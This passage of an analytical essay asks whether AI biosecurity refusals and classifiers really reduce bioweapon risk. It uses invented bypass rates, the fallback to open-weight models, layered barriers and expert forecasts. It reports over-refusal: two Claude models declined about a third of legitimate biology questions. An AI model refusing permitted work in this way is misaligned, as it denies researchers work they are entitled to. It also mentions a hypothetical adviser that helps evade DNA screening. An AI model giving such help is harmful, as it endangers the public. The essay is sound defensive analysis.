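Less expensive models also catch up quickly. On a protein design test reported by Anthropic, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 percent, compared with 79.1 percent for Mythos 5.1, the company's strongest biology model only weeks earlier. This shows that a company can't prepare once, for one flagship model, and then relax the rules for its other models. The result does not show that Opus 5.5 is dangerous, because protein design is part of ordinary drug research as well as a possible risk.

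Preparation by developers of closed models would help least if a dangerous ability appeared first in an open-weight model. That seems unlikely at the moment, because open models trail the best closed ones by months on general tests, but training on closed models' answers may shorten the lag. Anthropic says it traced more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to train its own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's experiments found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities, including biological ones, even if the copied answers contain little biology. Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain about copying, but if the finding is right, refusing biology questions would not keep dangerous biological abilities from spreading.

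A lead of a few months would be more useful in biology if companies used it to give vaccine developers verified access first. Companies that host open models could also run the classifiers that developers of closed models have learned to build, though these would not cover copies that people download.

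## How to tell theater from partial protection

Outsiders can't repeat a developer's internal tests, but they can ask four questions about any safeguard, whether it sits in a chatbot or an airport:

1. Does it lower the chance of success for some real group of attackers, after allowing for those who find another route?
2. What does it cost people who mean no harm?
3. Would the organization that runs it notice if it stopped working?
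4. Do the public claims about it match its measured effect?

A measure that protects against nobody is theater in Schneier's 2009 sense, however cheap or honestly described it is. A measure that stops a few attackers but places an enormous burden on everyone else gives some protection, but isn't worth having. A measure that works today can unintentionally become theater if nobody would notice it failing. Exaggerated claims don't reduce the protection a measure gives, but they can lead governments and the public to neglect other protections.

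Answering the question about attackers requires estimating who they are, how much the chatbot helps them, and what they do after a refusal.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose that 100 people want to make a biological weapon. Most are novices, a few have relevant training, and one is an expert.

| | Novices | Trained | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Chance of success without a chatbot | 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |
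| Chance of success with an unguarded chatbot | 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| Share who can bypass the safeguards | 30% | 60% | 100% |

Multiplying the number of people in each group by their chance of success, and adding up the groups, gives the expected number of successful attacks. Without a chatbot it is

$$90 \times 0.0001 + 9 \times 0.005 + 1 \times 0.05 = 0.104.$$

With an unguarded chatbot it is 0.240, so the chatbot adds 0.136. Novices account for 0.081 of that, trained people for 0.045 and the expert for 0.010.

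With the safeguards on, people who can bypass them get the chatbot's full help, and everyone else has the same chance as before chatbots existed. If $b$ is the share of a group that can bypass the safeguards, the group's chance of success is

$$p_g = b\,p_1 + (1-b)\,p_0.$$

That comes to 0.037 percent for novices, 0.8 percent for trained people and 6 percent for the expert, and the expected number of successes falls to 0.165. The safeguards have removed about 55 percent of the risk the chatbot added, although most of the trained people and nearly a third of the novices got past them.

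Now suppose that blocked users can download an open-weight model that is almost as good, giving novices a 0.08 percent chance of success and trained people a 0.9 percent chance. The total rises to 0.224, and the safeguards remove only about 12 percent of the added risk.

In this second version, a critic could quote a 12 percent reduction and the company a 60 percent reduction, and both would be describing the same drop of 0.016 expected successful attacks. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret either figure. The 12 percent compares the safeguards with a world that has no chatbots. But if the open-weight model is available anyway, withdrawing the company's chatbot would still leave 0.213 expected successes, assuming the expert does equally well with either model. Without safeguards, the company's chatbot would add only 0.027 to that, and the safeguards remove 60 percent of the addition.

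### Which inputs drive the result

The risk that safeguards remove depends on three things in each group: how many people there are, how many of them the safeguards stop, and how much worse those people do as a result. If $n$ is the number of people in a group and $p_w$ is their chance of success with the next best option, the total is

$$\sum n\,(1-b)\,(p_1-p_w).$$

The table changes one input at a time.

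| Change to the example | Expected attacks prevented | Share of added risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (no open-weight model) | 0.075 | 55% |
| 90% of novices can bypass, not 30% | 0.026 | 19% |
| All trained people can bypass | 0.057 | 42% |
| The chatbot gives novices no help | 0.018 | 33% |
| Five experts, not one | 0.075 | 42% |
| Half of blocked users switch to the open-weight model | 0.045 | 33% |
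| All blocked users switch | 0.016 | 12% |

In this example, novices account for about three quarters of the risk that the safeguards remove, because there are many of them and few can get past a refusal. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a chatbot raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. An experiment with 153 people, like the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, is far too small to detect that tenfold increase.

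Adding four experts whom the safeguards can't stop makes the safeguards look less effective, because it lowers the percentage of attacks prevented without changing the number.

The arithmetic also assumes that, within each group, people who can bypass the safeguards are no better at laboratory work than people who can't. If the 30 percent of novices who can bypass them would account for 60 percent of the added risk from novices, the safeguards remove 37 percent of the added risk overall rather than 55 percent. Nobody has measured how closely the two abilities are related, and the crime studies give only a rough idea of how many blocked people would switch.

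Counting successes also treats all attacks as equally bad. An expert's attack might kill far more people than a novice's, in which case the example makes the safeguards look more effective than they are.

### Cost, unnoticed failures and public claims

Displacement can change whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose the 100 attackers are one year's total and an average success would do $1 billion of harm. The safeguards are then worth about $75 million a year if blocked users have no good alternative, and about $16 million if all of them switch to the open-weight model. If refusals cost legitimate researchers $40 million a year, the safeguards are worth that cost in the first case but not in the second.

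One way to control how much safeguards interfere with legitimate questions is to set a limit in advance. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) set it at 20 percent of those questions. On one set of legitimate biology questions, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32 percent, while Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. The two Claude models were over the limit before Mahato added any filters, and no filter could bring them under it, because a filter can't restore an answer that the model refused to give.

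Safeguard failures are hard to notice because successful attacks are rare. In the worked example, the chance that none of the 100 attackers succeeds is about 85 percent with the safeguards on and 78 percent with them off. A year without a successful attack is therefore almost no evidence that the safeguards work. Telling the two situations apart by counting attacks would take more than 500 such groups of 100 attackers, so the answer would come too late to be useful.

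A company has to look for smaller failures instead. It could hire testers to send dangerous requests through ordinary accounts without warning its reviewers, then record how many requests the classifier blocks and how long the others go unnoticed. Somebody would also have to judge the answers that got through. Mahato tried using AI systems from three model families to judge what information remained in an answer, and none met the reliability standards he had set in advance. Developers use different judges, so the result doesn't show that a company's grading is wrong, but it is a good reason to have biologists check a sample.

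A company can also credit a useless safeguard with protection that another one provides. Mahato tested three extra filters, placing each behind each of two commercial models. To pass, a combination had to block more dual-use requests than matching harmless ones without blocking more than 20 percent of a separate set of ordinary biology tasks. Two of the six combinations passed, both with Claude Opus, which on its own refused dual-use requests 55.3 percentage points more often than harmless ones. One of the added filters left that gap unchanged and the other narrowed it by 4.3 points, so anyone who looked only at the combined results would have wrongly concluded that the filters worked.

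To check a company's public claims, an outsider needs to know what its evidence can support. A refusal rate shows that a model declines certain test questions. A bug bounty shows how hard it was for a particular set of testers to get past the safeguards. Neither shows how much less people achieve with the safeguards on, and even a trial that measured this wouldn't show that fewer attacks happen. Mahato's paper lists the strongest claim each of its results supports. The list includes real-world biological risk, for which he makes no claim because he didn't measure it. Developers could publish the same kind of list with each new model.

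### Several barriers in a row

Screening of DNA orders and reports about suspicious accounts are two of the barriers behind a chatbot's safeguards. The usual argument for layered defense is that if an attacker has to get past several barriers, and passes each with probability $q_1$, $q_2$ and so on, the chance of getting past all of them is the product

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_k.$$

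A chatbot's safeguards don't fit this formula neatly, because a refusal doesn't stop anyone from continuing without the chatbot. But the worked example gives them an equivalent pass rate. They cut expected successes from 0.240 to 0.165, so they let through about 69 percent of the danger, or 93 percent when blocked users switch to the open-weight model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that screening DNA orders stops half of the remaining attempts and that reporting accounts stops a fifth of what is left. Without the open-weight model, the expected number of successes is

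$$0.240 \times 0.69 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \approx 0.066.$$

None of the three barriers is impressive, but together they remove nearly three quarters of the danger.

This multiplication is valid only if getting past one barrier makes it no easier to get past the next, which is why the Frontier Model Forum wants barriers with "uncorrelated failure modes". A capable chatbot could break this assumption by helping with several steps. GovAI calls this possibility an "AI Ops Coach", a future system that helps plan an attack, including how to get around DNA order screening and avoid the police.

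Suppose that everyone who bypasses the chatbot's safeguards gets such an adviser, and that for these people screening stops only a fifth of attempts and reporting a tenth. The people who bypassed the safeguards account for 0.141 of the 0.165 expected successes, and the blocked users for the other 0.024. The total is now

$$0.141 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.024 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \approx 0.111,$$

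about two thirds higher than the 0.066 that simple multiplication gave.

This dependence weakens the defense as a whole but makes the chatbot's own safeguards more valuable. Turning them off raises the total from 0.066 to 0.096 when the adviser doesn't help with the other barriers, and from 0.111 to 0.173 when it does. The second increase is about twice as large because every attacker then has help with every barrier. So a critic who uses the adviser argument to dismiss layered defense must also accept that refusals matter more than they seemed to.

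It is uncertain whether current models could be such an adviser. Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 found no reliable way for a model to design working DNA that evaded screening, but screening has its own weaknesses. In their review, *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026) conclude that checking orders and customers remains essential but is no longer enough alone. They cite AI design tools, uneven rules between countries and unclear legal liability.

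Barriers can also strengthen each other. A RAND report from August 2026 proposes nine measures. One of them, described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), is to pool warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. A strange conversation or a strange order might look like noise on its own, but a person behind both would deserve attention. A DNA supplier would then be more likely to stop someone whom the chatbot company had flagged.

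The RAND report also argues that different barriers stop different attackers. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training, but it will mostly fail against a state program, which governments have to deter by other means. The expert in the worked example always bypasses the chatbot's safeguards, so only the other barriers can reduce the risk from that expert. ScholarPeer says that the hardest of RAND's measures would take more than four years to build and that several would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

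### What forecasters estimate

Nobody knows the real values of the inputs in the example, so some researchers have asked experts to estimate the overall risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The experts' median estimate was a 0.3 percent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. That rose to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4 percent with safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders.

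The 1.5 percent and 0.4 percent risk estimates belong to different scenarios, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of safeguards. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the 0.4 percent estimate for a scenario in which AI lets half of all non-experts make a live influenza virus. The median estimate there was 1.25 percent without countermeasures. It fell to 0.4 percent with a package of countermeasures in which the leading models stay closed, their developers defend them against jailbreaks, and major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The package removes about 89 percent of the added risk, but nobody can credit that reduction to refusals, since order screening might account for most of it. Keeping the models closed also removes the open-weight alternative, which accounted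 for the difference between 55 percent and 12 percent in the worked example.

The median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast then implied a risk of about 1.5 percent. But a survey of 77 forecasters that began after August 2025 again produced a median of 0.3 percent for 2028, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The surveys had different participants, and the later one defined an outbreak more broadly, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, it suggests that before experts see a test score, they overestimate how much it will worry them.

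The same forecasters also overestimated how well novices with chatbots would do in the laboratory. Before Hong and colleagues' results came out, the median forecaster expected 27 percent of these novices to finish the central tasks, and the median virologist expected 40 percent. The actual figure was 5.2 percent. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent of the chatbot group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded, they gave a median of 0.7 percent. A fivefold gain for novices would thus roughly double their estimate of the risk, which fits the view that much of the danger doesn't come from novices.

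The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1 percent or more. Their answers moved closer together after they saw the trial results and each other's forecasts.

GovAI's 2025 report makes a more explicit calculation, like the worked example but with estimates instead of invented figures. It divides possible lone attackers into people with laboratory doctorates, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. It then estimates how many could make a virus, how many would try, and how often an attack would become an epidemic. If AI let an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan the attack, the estimated chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to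 1.0 percent a year, assuming nobody added further protections. GovAI puts the extra harm at about $100 billion a year. Even safeguards that removed only 12 percent of the added risk would therefore be worth $12 billion a year, far more than refusals plausibly cost researchers.

No published trial has found gains that large for people with so little training. GovAI's 1.0 percent estimate also has a range of 0.15 to 13 percent, so a safeguard that halved the added risk would have an effect much smaller than the uncertainty about the risk.
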